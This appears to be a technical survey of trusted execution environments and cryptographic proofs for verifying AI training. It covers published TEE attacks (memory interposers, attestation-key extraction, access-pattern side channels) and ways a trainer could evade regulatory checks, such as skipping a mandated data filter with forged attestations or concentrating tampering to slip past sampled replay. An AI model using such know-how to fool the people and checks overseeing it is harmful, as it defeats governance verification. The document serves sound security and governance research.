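The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that would let a GPU or network card access a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues explain that it works with two other protocols. The device first proves its identity through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) then protects the PCIe link in hardware. TDISP controls when the device joins and leaves the virtual machine's trusted environment.

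On AMD servers, a hardware check normally prevents any device from reading or writing a guest's private memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's version of this standard lifts that restriction for a device once the guest has verified its identity and firmware. Data then go straight to private memory, without a bounce buffer or CPU encryption. If the link ran at the unprotected speed, the 10 GB witness would take about 0.2 seconds to export. Asad and Grunseid point out that GPUDirect RDMA could also work inside the protected environment if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP.

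As of October 2026, trainers can't count on having it. *CVM-Store*, from that month, describes the necessary hardware as "not yet widely commercially available". AMD and Intel have both developed processor support, but Schambach and colleagues wrote earlier in the year that Nvidia's confidential GPUs did not yet support either company's version. Asad and Grunseid say that the hardware and driver support isn't shipping for their B200 system, though Gu and colleagues had expected Blackwell to include it.

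Under TDISP, the verifier would have to check the network card's firmware as well as the GPU's, because a card with direct access to private memory becomes part of the trusted computing base. TDISP wouldn't speed up NVLink traffic, which doesn't travel over PCIe, so single-server training would keep whatever part of its 11–24% overhead comes from communication between GPUs.

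## Demonstrated attacks and the vendors' responses

Since 2015, researchers have broken every guarantee that a training run needs from a TEE. They have read protected memory, tracked which parts of memory a program uses, altered memory or restored old contents, and forged attestations. Some of these attacks need only the software control that a cloud administrator has, while others need brief access to the server's motherboard. Intel and AMD have patched many of the software attacks, but they exclude physical attacks and some side channels from the protection they promise.

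### Reading protected memory

Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that such attacks let other software on the same machine read protected memory. Foreshadow needed no physical access, and its discoverers extracted SGX attestation keys as well as enclave data. Intel responded with new attestation keys for updated machines and with microcode that also slowed enclave calls.

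An attacker can also learn from encrypted memory without decrypting it. SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic, like that of SGX on servers, so a hypervisor that can read the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list several attacks that recovered secrets this way. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone with a probe on the memory bus.

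In a training run, this weakness exposes some values more than others. The cipher encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight two-byte gradients. The same eight gradients rarely recur together, so an observer learns little from their ciphertext. But a block that contains only a yes-or-no diagnosis and padding has two possible ciphertexts at a given address. If the trainer reuses the same buffer for every batch, an observer who knows a few patients' diagnoses can work out the rest.

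Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that stole the input data of neural networks running in TEEs. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights.

### Following which memory a program uses

In 2015, Xu, Cui and Peinado showed that an operating system can use page faults alone to trace the sequence of pages a protected program touches. From that sequence, they recovered text documents and the outlines of images. SGX leaves the operating system in control of the page tables by design, so Intel can't remove this weakness with a simple patch.

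Confidential virtual machines leak in a similar way. TDXRay, a 2026 tool that runs on the host, traces which pages and 64-byte cache lines a TDX virtual machine uses. *TDXRay* reports that AMD considers these techniques known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and that AMD advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. *SNPeek*, which presents a toolkit for measuring side-channel leakage on production SEV-SNP processors, reports the same assessment from AMD.

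An attacker with physical access can read addresses from the memory bus. Lee, Jung and colleagues demonstrated this on an enclave in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). Encryption hid the data on the bus but not the addresses. Their probe could detect only the accesses that missed the processor's last-level cache.

Embedding lookups can reveal the training text to an observer who sees only which memory pages are accessed. A language model stores one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and fetches that row whenever the token appears. With 4,096 numbers per row at two bytes each, a row fills 8 KiB, which is exactly two 4 KiB pages if the table starts at a page boundary. The observer can then list the tokens in order from the page numbers. With 768 numbers per row, each page overlaps three or four rows, but a trace of cache lines still identifies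 the token.

The trainer can hide the lookups by reading every row each time, multiplying the whole table by a matrix of zeros and ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a batch of 8,192, this takes about $3.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations, roughly 1% of a training step for the seven-billion-parameter model in the witness-export estimate. The precaution matters mainly on CPUs, including a CPU that computes the proof, because a protected GPU keeps its memory inside the chip package, out of reach of these attacks.

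Private batch selection has the same problem. In the private mode of Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the proof conceals which examples the sampler chose, but a host can still learn the choice by watching which records the sampler fetches. The trainer can avoid this by loading the whole dataset into the TEE, shuffling it once per epoch and then reading it in order. The shuffle must also access memory in a fixed pattern, which a sorting network does because it compares the same pairs of positions whatever the records contain.

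For 200,000 records of 4 KiB each, a common sorting network pads the list to $2^{18}$ places and makes 171 passes over about 1 GB. Reading and writing the data on every pass at 9 GB/s takes about 41 seconds, while proving the epoch's 3,125 steps at 17 seconds each takes nearly 15 hours. These estimates suggest that the extra computation is practical for fine-tuning. The programming effort may be the bigger obstacle, since a developer has to find and rewrite every branch and table lookup that depends on a secret.

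### Altering memory or restoring old contents

BadRAM, a 2024 attack, makes a memory module report more capacity than it has. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. The server maker MiTAC Computing warns customers that an attacker could overwrite physical memory this way. According to the news report *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*, the technique works on DDR4 and DDR5 memory. An attacker may not need physical access if the manufacturer left the module's configuration chip unlocked. AMD issued firmware updates and recommended using locked modules.

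Battering RAM (2025) bypasses the start-up check for false memory capacity. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its slot, which behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses later. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the hardware cost below 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers and lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. On SGX, the researchers could read and write protected memory at will.

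Intel doesn't plan to assign Battering RAM a CVE (an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities), because it considers such physical attacks out of scope. It recommends a memory-integrity mode on newer Xeons, but this doesn't help owners of older DDR4 servers. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it also plans no mitigation for attacks of this type.

Other attacks on memory integrity need only administrator privileges. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and in October 2025 AMD disclosed that an attacker could write to this table while SEV-SNP was starting up. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists the affected server processors, from Zen 3 to Zen 5, and the available updates. The Fabricked attack, which AMD disclosed in April 2026, changes how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up. AMD's *SEV-SNP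 Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but its table of fixes also includes Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors, so operators should follow the table. Two more software attacks, CacheWarp and StackWarp, corrupt the state of a running virtual machine, and AMD has also issued updates for both.

### Forging attestation

The 2025 WireTap attack uses an interposer that only observes the memory bus. Because SGX on servers encrypts memory deterministically, the researchers could build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to predictable values. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than \$1,000.

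TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies both SGX and TDX attestations. They could then use an unprotected computer to sign a TDX report for any measurement. Their memory-probing setup cost under \$1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about \$170,000.

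Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the workload without any TEE. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. This worked because they could forge the TDX report that should have tied the GPU to a protected virtual machine. They demonstrated the attack on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala, which supplies the hardware for Succinct's private proving.

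Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite Ciphertext Hiding. According to the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, TEE.fail also extracted AMD attestation keys, but the researchers don't claim this in their own summary.

For AMD, the more serious attack on attestation came in May 2026 and needs no physical access. It concerns the keys that SEV-SNP uses to sign attestation reports. AMD derives these keys from a root seed in each chip in a way that should limit the damage from old firmware. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware,

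$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = \mathsf{H}(s_i),$$

and firmware version $v$ receives only $s_v$. Version 20 can compute the seed for version 19 by hashing its own, but it can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. If someone breaks version 20, a verifier can demand version 21 or later and still trust the signature.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They exploited an old firmware flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor (an attack they call MilanLaunchy), then exploited the lack of write protection on the chip's fuses to obtain the seed (BadFuse). From the seed they could compute the signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

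AMD, in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD answered that no action seemed necessary because it depends on the first. This answer is unconvincing, because a dishonest operator can reinstall the firmware from before 2021, extract the seed, and forge a report that shows the newest version. AMD introduced versioned keys to prevent this kind of rollback. Shen and Qin's proposed repairs involve hardware changes, so a data owner would be prudent to reject all attestations from Milan processors.

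| Attack | Access needed | Protection affected | What the attacker gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-fault tracing (2015) | Control of the operating system | SGX | Access patterns | Rewritten software |
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software | SGX | Enclave data and attestation keys | Microcode and new keys |
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief physical access, sometimes only software | SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Firmware |
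| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | SGX and SEV-SNP, on DDR4 | Reading, altering and replaying memory | None for affected servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | SGX, on DDR4 | Attestation key | None |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus the kernel | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Nvidia's GPU attestation | Intel attestation keys and secrets inside an AMD virtual machine | None |
| Fabricked (2026) | Administrator | SEV-SNP | Control over guest memory integrity | Firmware |
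| TDXRay (2026) | Software on the host | TDX | Access patterns | Rewritten software |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (2026) | Software | SEV-SNP, on EPYC Milan | Root seed for attestation keys | None for the seed extraction |

### When the trainer owns the machine

AMD declined to mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel's position on the other interposer attacks is similar. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that memory encryption does protect against passive physical attacks, such as reading a removed memory module. The vendors exclude active tampering with a running server.

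The vendors' position makes sense for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider guards the building and has little reason to put interposers in its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing so would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The hospital mainly needs protection from software attacks, which the vendors do design against.

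The position fails when the party under inspection owns the machine. Suppose a regulator requires an AI company to filter certain biology papers out of its training data, and the company offers an attestation as evidence that the filter ran. The company trains in its own data centre, so its own staff guard the server, control the kernel and have all the time they need. They could extract a key from one processor, skip the filter, train on ordinary GPUs and sign a report containing the approved filter's measurement. The regulator's checks would all pass, and a training proof wouldn't reveal that the filter was skipped.

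The equipment for TEE.fail costs about \$1,000, which would rent a server with eight H200s for 50 hours at Zhou's price of \$2.50 per GPU-hour. That expense would not deter a company that spends weeks training on hundreds of servers, and the company could keep using the extracted key for later runs.

Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that adopted TEEs so that users would not have to trust the operators. Many of these networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. In one of them, Secret Network, the researchers extracted a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that protects every confidential contract. The attack didn't require a forged attestation, so it would still work if Intel secured its attestation keys.

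The vendors don't apply their threat models strictly. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to counter an attack on its security processor, even though the attack requires physical access, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes as outside the threat model. AMD also patched BadRAM. Whether firmware can fix the problem seems to predict AMD's response better than whether the attack is physical. A similar fix for interposer attacks seems unlikely, because Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

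### Updates, revocation and proof of location

A firmware update with new keys is the best defence against a software flaw. In 2025, for example, AMD fixed a fault in how its processors check microcode signatures. AMD says a confidential virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that the fix is in place. The operator has to update the BIOS image and restart the server, so a long training run must stop and resume from a checkpoint. The verifier must also check the firmware version, because a server that is still vulnerable can pass a check of the signature alone. For the Fabricked attack, the verifier must require at least version 28 of the SEV-SNP firmware on Zen 4 processors and at least version 5 on Zen 5, because each processor family has its own numbering.

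Revocation is weaker, because a vendor can revoke a key only if it knows that someone has extracted it, and a passive probe leaves no trace in the server's software. People may also rely on training records for years, and once a key has leaked, a signature from before the leak looks the same as a forgery from after it. An auditor can still accept attestations from before the leak if a notary recorded each one when the trainer made it and somebody can date the leak. For a flaw like BadFuse, the vendor would have to revoke a whole processor generation, including the chips of honest owners.

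Physical attacks require a different remedy, which is to establish where the machine is. An ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own signing key that the cloud provider certifies. In their stronger version, for rented physical servers, the process works roughly as follows:

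1. The server measures its own start-up software and records the result in the TPM.
2. The TPM releases a second signing key only if those measurements match an approved configuration.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks the TDX report, the TPM evidence and the link between them.

This prevents what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine at home and forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Their prototype runs on Google Cloud with TDX. The method doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that TDX uses to record measurements after launch.

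This defence has a gap because its security proof assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, and TEE.fail makes such forgeries possible. Someone who has extracted a key from a processor at home could forge the TDX report and try to pair it with TPM evidence from a rented server. The verifier should therefore also keep a list of individual processors known to be in guarded buildings, which Chuang and colleagues describe as a more restrictive option and several blockchain projects are implementing. A key from any processor outside the list would then be useless. The list would also reveal a processor whose identity appeared on two servers at once. Someone would have to update the list whenever a technician replaced a chip.

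Both measures add the cloud provider to the trusted parties, which is reasonable when the provider has no stake in the result. They don't help when the trainer owns the data centre, because they would prove only that the machine is in the trainer's building. The regulator would need to put its own seals, cameras and inspectors there, or require the trainer to do the sensitive work at a neutral company's site. Moving a data filter to such a site is feasible, since it may need only a few servers, but moving a large training cluster would be far more disruptive.

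### How governance researchers weigh TEEs

Some AI governance researchers want to use TEEs to help enforce limits on AI development. Gloria Z's assessment comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In Gloria Z's scheme, a data centre would run only approved software, which could enforce safety filters and log how much computation it performs. Each chip would attest that it is running this software without revealing what users type.

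Gloria Z considers current TEEs "unacceptably vulnerable" for treaty verification. The inspected country has physical access to the chips, so it can easily extract keys with an interposer. It might also influence a chip vendor, and whoever controls the vendor's signing keys can produce valid attestations without owning a chip. Gloria Z therefore thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

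Gloria Z still argues for building on TEEs now, for three reasons. Much of the hardware and verification software already exists, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs for private AI services. Purpose-built governance chips would take years to design and manufacture. Zero-knowledge proofs, the main cryptographic alternative, slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Gloria Z considers the known attacks numerous but fixable, and expects commercial demand for privacy to lead companies to fund many of the repairs. For the longer term, Gloria Z recommends open hardware designs that rival countries could each inspect.

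The commercial case for stronger enclaves is weakest for physical attacks. Companies that sell private AI services need to convince customers that a dishonest operator can't cheaply read their chats, but Gloria Z concedes that these companies gain little from resisting a nation-state. Intel and AMD, which sell mainly to customers who trust the data centre, have not fixed the vulnerabilities that interposer attacks exploit. A regulator or treaty body would probably have to pay for stronger hardware or make it a legal requirement.

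Even a perfect TEE would leave some computation unaccounted for, because a server can run a hidden virtual machine alongside an approved one, and neither can detect the other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. An operator who diverted 1% of that capacity would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. Detecting this would require evidence from outside the TEE, such as power and network measurements, surprise tests of what a GPU holds in memory, and recomputation of randomly chosen workloads. Gloria Z thinks there is no settled way to limit hidden computation, even in a data centre at a known location.

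## Measured costs of proofs and of checking without an enclave

A regulator who cannot trust an attestation from the trainer's own data centre can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the chip. The trainer can prove the run mathematically, or keep records that let someone re-run parts of it. The published costs of these methods are hard to compare because some cover a whole training run and others only a claim about the finished model.

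### Why a training step is expensive to prove

A GPU has hardware for multiplying 16-bit numbers. A proof system works in a finite field, typically the integers modulo a large prime. The SNARK version of Verifiable Fine-Tuning uses a prime near $2^{255}$, so each number takes 32 bytes instead of two, and the GPU has to assemble every multiplication from many smaller ones. The proof's circuit also has to rescale each product and check that it hasn't overflowed.

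Matrix products are easier to prove than their size suggests, because a technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a whole product to claims about a few random points, much as Freivalds' check does with a random vector. Functions such as softmax are harder because field arithmetic has no exponentials. The prover typically uses a public table of permitted input-output pairs and shows that every pair it used is in the table. A practical table can't list every input, so the circuit interpolates between entries, which is one reason Akgül and colleagues need an error tolerance.

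AdamW adds a square root and a division for every trainable parameter at every step. Full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model needs seven billion of each per step, and the prover must also commit to two running averages for every parameter. A rank-8 LoRA run with 8.4 million trainable parameters needs about 830 times fewer square roots and divisions.

This work repeats for thousands of steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. A trainer can spread the proofs over many machines, but only after training has produced the intermediate states.

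### What the published proofs establish

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that zkDL, an early proof system for neural-network training (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), takes under a second to prove each update for 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) takes about 15 minutes per training iteration on VGG-11, an image classifier. At these rates, 10,000 steps would take less than three hours with zkDL and about 104 days with Kaizen. Both figures are second-hand and come from different tests, so the 900-fold difference is not a reliable measure of the systems' relative speed.

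| System | Model | What the proof establishes | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Training updates | Under 1 s per update | – | – |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | Training iterations | About 15 min per iteration | – | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Unnamed language model, LoRA rank 8 | The whole fine-tuning run | 16.8 s per step | 0.18 s | 4.1 MB |
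| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Same, rank 16 | The whole fine-tuning run | 31.2 s per step | 0.18 s | About 4 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 41–59 s in total | Under 0.5 s | – |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | Same | 131 s in total | Under 0.5 s | – |

ZKBoost (February 2026) also proves training itself, but for ensembles of decision trees. Its circuit has no backpropagation or AdamW state, so its overhead is a poor guide to the overhead of proving language-model training.

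The zkLLMPoT times are short for models of that size because the proof doesn't cover training. The auditor first chooses a way to score the model, such as its average loss in predicting the next word, and an acceptable range of scores. The auditor reveals the test text only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then runs the model on the text and proves the resulting score, working back layer by layer from the output to the input.

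This proof would support a claim that a committed model predicts medical text well. It wouldn't show which records the trainer used or whether they followed the manifest. Liang and colleagues suggest that an unusually low loss on one passage can hint that the model memorized it, but this is statistical evidence about the data, not a proof. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers. The timings come from benchmarks of the main operators rather than from one complete proof.

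### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

At the reported rates for sequences of 2,048 tokens, proving a 10,000-step run with Verifiable Fine-Tuning would take:

| LoRA rank | One prover | 100 provers in parallel | 100 provers, plus folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168,000 s, or 46.7 hours | 28 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 16 | 312,000 s, or 86.7 hours | 52 minutes | 61 minutes |

Folding the step proofs into one certificate took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The parallel times assume that the work divides perfectly and that disks can supply the witnesses fast enough, although Akgül and colleagues ran into a disk bottleneck.

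Each of these "provers" is a server with two to four 80 GB GPUs, so 100 of them could require 400 GPUs. Parallel proving saves time but not money. If one proof occupies four GPUs, the rank-8 run needs 187 GPU-hours. At Zhou's price of \$2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost about \$470, and the rank-16 run would cost about \$870. To keep pace with rank-8 training at one second per step, the trainer would need 17 servers.

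Time grows faster than sequence length. Doubling the length to 4,096 tokens raised the rank-8 time from 16.8 to 40 seconds. Hiding which examples the sampler chose added only about 6%.

There is good reason to doubt that these rates hold for a large model. The stated batch size is 64, so a step covers 131,072 tokens. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, a single set of activations for one layer would take 17 GB at 32 bytes per number, but the prover's peak memory for the entire step was 23.6 GB. Either the base model was much smaller, each proof covered only part of the batch, or the prover handled the witness in pieces.

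The effect of rank is also odd. The forward pass through the frozen weights doesn't depend on rank and should take up much of the proof. Yet doubling the rank from 8 to 16 added 14.4 seconds, and extending a straight line through those two results to rank zero leaves only 2.4 seconds for everything that doesn't depend on rank.

zkLLMPoT offers a rough comparison. If its smaller models took 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens, proving the forward pass took 80 to 115 milliseconds per token. Verifiable Fine-Tuning would be doing the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update in 0.13 milliseconds per token, more than 600 times faster. Different hardware and a smaller model could account for some of this. Even if each proof covered only one sequence, it would still be about ten times faster per token. The 10,000-step estimate is therefore a calculation from one group's reported rate,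 and a trainer with a seven-billion-parameter model should expect to pay more.

### Committing to every step and checking a few

A trainer can avoid proving every step by committing to all of them and letting someone check a sample. *Training Witnesses* does this by replaying random steps during the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for cloud fine-tuning that lets the customer choose what to re-run afterwards. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes combining logs with proofs for the largest training runs.

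| Design | What the trainer commits to | What gets checked | Overhead during training | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and batch at every step | About 1% of steps, by replay | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory (measured, 2.02 billion parameters) | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |
| Jin and colleagues | Hashes of the states at the edges of blocks of layers and steps | Blocks the customer picks, by re-execution | 11–36% for two language models, 25–83% for two vision models (measured) | A CPU enclave |
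| Peigné and colleagues | The training specification and intermediate results | Proofs of steps, alongside observed network traffic | Single-digit percentage (projected) | Whatever records the network traffic |

In *Training Witnesses*, "witness" means the published record, not the secret input to a proof. Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first shrink each weight matrix by projecting it onto a few fixed directions. For a row with weights (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, and the record contains a hash of that number. Changing either weight alone changes the result, but changing both to (3.8, 3.4) leaves it at 5. In general, a change that goes undetected by $l$ such directions must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in the row.

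A pseudorandom draw determines whether a step is replayed, and it happens only after the trainer has recorded the states before and after that step. A replay runs the declared update again and compares the projections, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. To save GPU memory, the system copies the old optimizer state to the host during each step and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones.

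AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a number of steps. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers, along with periodic checkpoints of the weights and optimizer states. It sends the customer only the hashes of this data. After training, the customer picks a block, and an enclave loads the block's saved inputs, repeats the computation, and compares the results with the saved outputs. The blocks are small enough for a CPU enclave even when the whole model is not. Training a small vision model entirely inside the CPU enclave took 211 seconds instead of 6.8.

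Larger blocks reduce the overhead because there are fewer edges to hash. For Qwen3-14B, the overhead fell from 28% with blocks of two layers and four steps to 11% with blocks of four layers and sixteen steps. Re-running one block took 30 seconds at the smaller size and 122 seconds at the larger.

Fully checking a Llama-3.1-8B training run on 2,048 examples would take nearly two hours of enclave time, while ordinary training on those examples took 63 seconds. This estimate assumes 48 seconds per block and about 140 blocks, the number implied by the detection probabilities that Jin and colleagues report. Checking one block in ten would take a customer about 11 minutes, and several enclaves could divide the work.

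The design by Peigné and colleagues is more ambitious, but its overhead is projected, not measured. One proof would cover the start of the run, others would cover steps during it, and further attestations would enforce policy limits throughout. The proof software would handle the GPU's own 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it wouldn't need a fixed-point approximation with a tolerance that a dishonest trainer could exploit. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, and they list 13 open problems. The projected overhead covers the training side, so it probably leaves out the cost of the machines that compute the proofs.

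### What a sample can miss

If a verifier replays a random 1% of training steps, the sampling formula gives a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 300 steps but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data tampering at the amounts that would matter for poisoning a model, but in those tests they spread the tampering evenly over the run. A trainer who could concentrate it in a few steps would be much less likely to be caught.

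Their formal guarantee is weaker still against a change that the projections miss. If the optimizer state is also correct, a replay catches the change only when the one randomly chosen weight is among those altered. Suppose a trainer alters a million weights out of 2.02 billion in this way during one step. The chance that the system replays the step and picks an altered weight is

$$0.01 \times \frac{10^6}{2.02 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{202{,}000}.$$

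Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes on a 100-million-parameter model, and the projections detected every one they plotted. This is encouraging but not conclusive. They used only changes that the projections can't detect in exact arithmetic, so the detections must have come from rounding or other numerical error, which an attacker working in higher precision might reduce.

AFTUNE's customer can improve the odds of catching a cheating provider by considering what the provider would gain. If the provider skips half the steps to save money, this affects blocks throughout the run, and checking 5% of them catches it 99.3% of the time. If the provider poisons 10% of the training data, checking a random 20% of the blocks catches it only 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks that take in training examples catches it 97.8% of the time. Altering a tenth of the weights at one step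 is the hardest to detect, and checking half of all the blocks catches it only 50% of the time.

The checks must also tolerate small numerical differences between GPU and CPU results. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor required changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than these differences. They only compared the differences with a single change, though, so a long run would still need a limit on total drift.

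### Who still has to be trusted

The low overhead of *Training Witnesses* depends on a program that runs on the trainer's machine, signs the record and decides which steps to replay. Obfuscation is supposed to stop the trainer from extracting the program's keys or changing its behaviour. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces this assumption with a zkVM, but they measured the obfuscated one. To test its security, they gave the software to an AI coding agent for eight hours, and the agent failed to forge a convincing record. This is weak evidence of security, because a trainer can study the program for months. For a regulator facing a well-funded company, the obfuscated program is a weaker basis for trust than an enclave, despite the known attacks on enclaves.

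AFTUNE doesn't need an enclave during training, but checking a proprietary model requires one because the customer isn't allowed to see the weights. The provider owns the machine that runs the check, so a provider that can forge attestations can falsely report that every block passed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a broken enclave undermines their guarantees.

A customer that is allowed to have the weights can check the training by re-running the blocks on its own computer, without an enclave. This is the simplest way to check integrity without relying on the chip, and it suits a hospital that outsources the fine-tuning of an open model on its own records. A regulator who isn't allowed to see the records can't use this method, because re-running a block requires the same inputs as training.

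AFTUNE stored between 131 and 304 GB of those inputs per 2,048 examples for the two language models. At the lower rate, one pass over 200,000 examples would fill about 13 TB. The provider has to keep the data until the customer finishes checking.

### Integrity can move, but secrecy cannot

For LoRA fine-tuning, a full proof can already replace the enclave's attestation that the arithmetic was correct and that the run used the committed examples and the settings in the manifest. Even if the rates reported by Akgül and colleagues are ten times too optimistic, the rank-8 run would cost about \$4,700 and take under five hours on 100 servers, which is affordable for a medical or financial model that has to pass an audit.

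None of the systems above has been measured proving the full training of a model with billions of parameters. Sampled checks are feasible at that scale and provide good evidence against skipped training or large-scale substitution of data. They can't rule out a single malicious step, and they depend on an enclave or an obfuscated program unless the auditor can re-run the work. A trainer who only needs to prove how well a finished model performs can do so in a minute or two with a system like zkLLMPoT, but that proof isn't evidence of how the model was trained.

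None of these methods protects the data from the machine's operator. A prover needs the batches and activations as inputs, and so does anyone who re-runs a step. The methods with lower overhead can increase the exposure. AFTUNE leaves terabytes of activations and gradients in the provider's storage, and *Training Witnesses* copies the optimizer state into the host's memory at every step.

The operator of the training machine can see a hospital's records even if the hospital generates the proofs on its own servers or splits the witness among several provers, because the machine has already processed the records in the clear. To keep them secret, the hospital would have to protect the training computation itself, either by running it inside an enclave or by training on encrypted or secret-shared data, and none of these proof and sampling systems does that.
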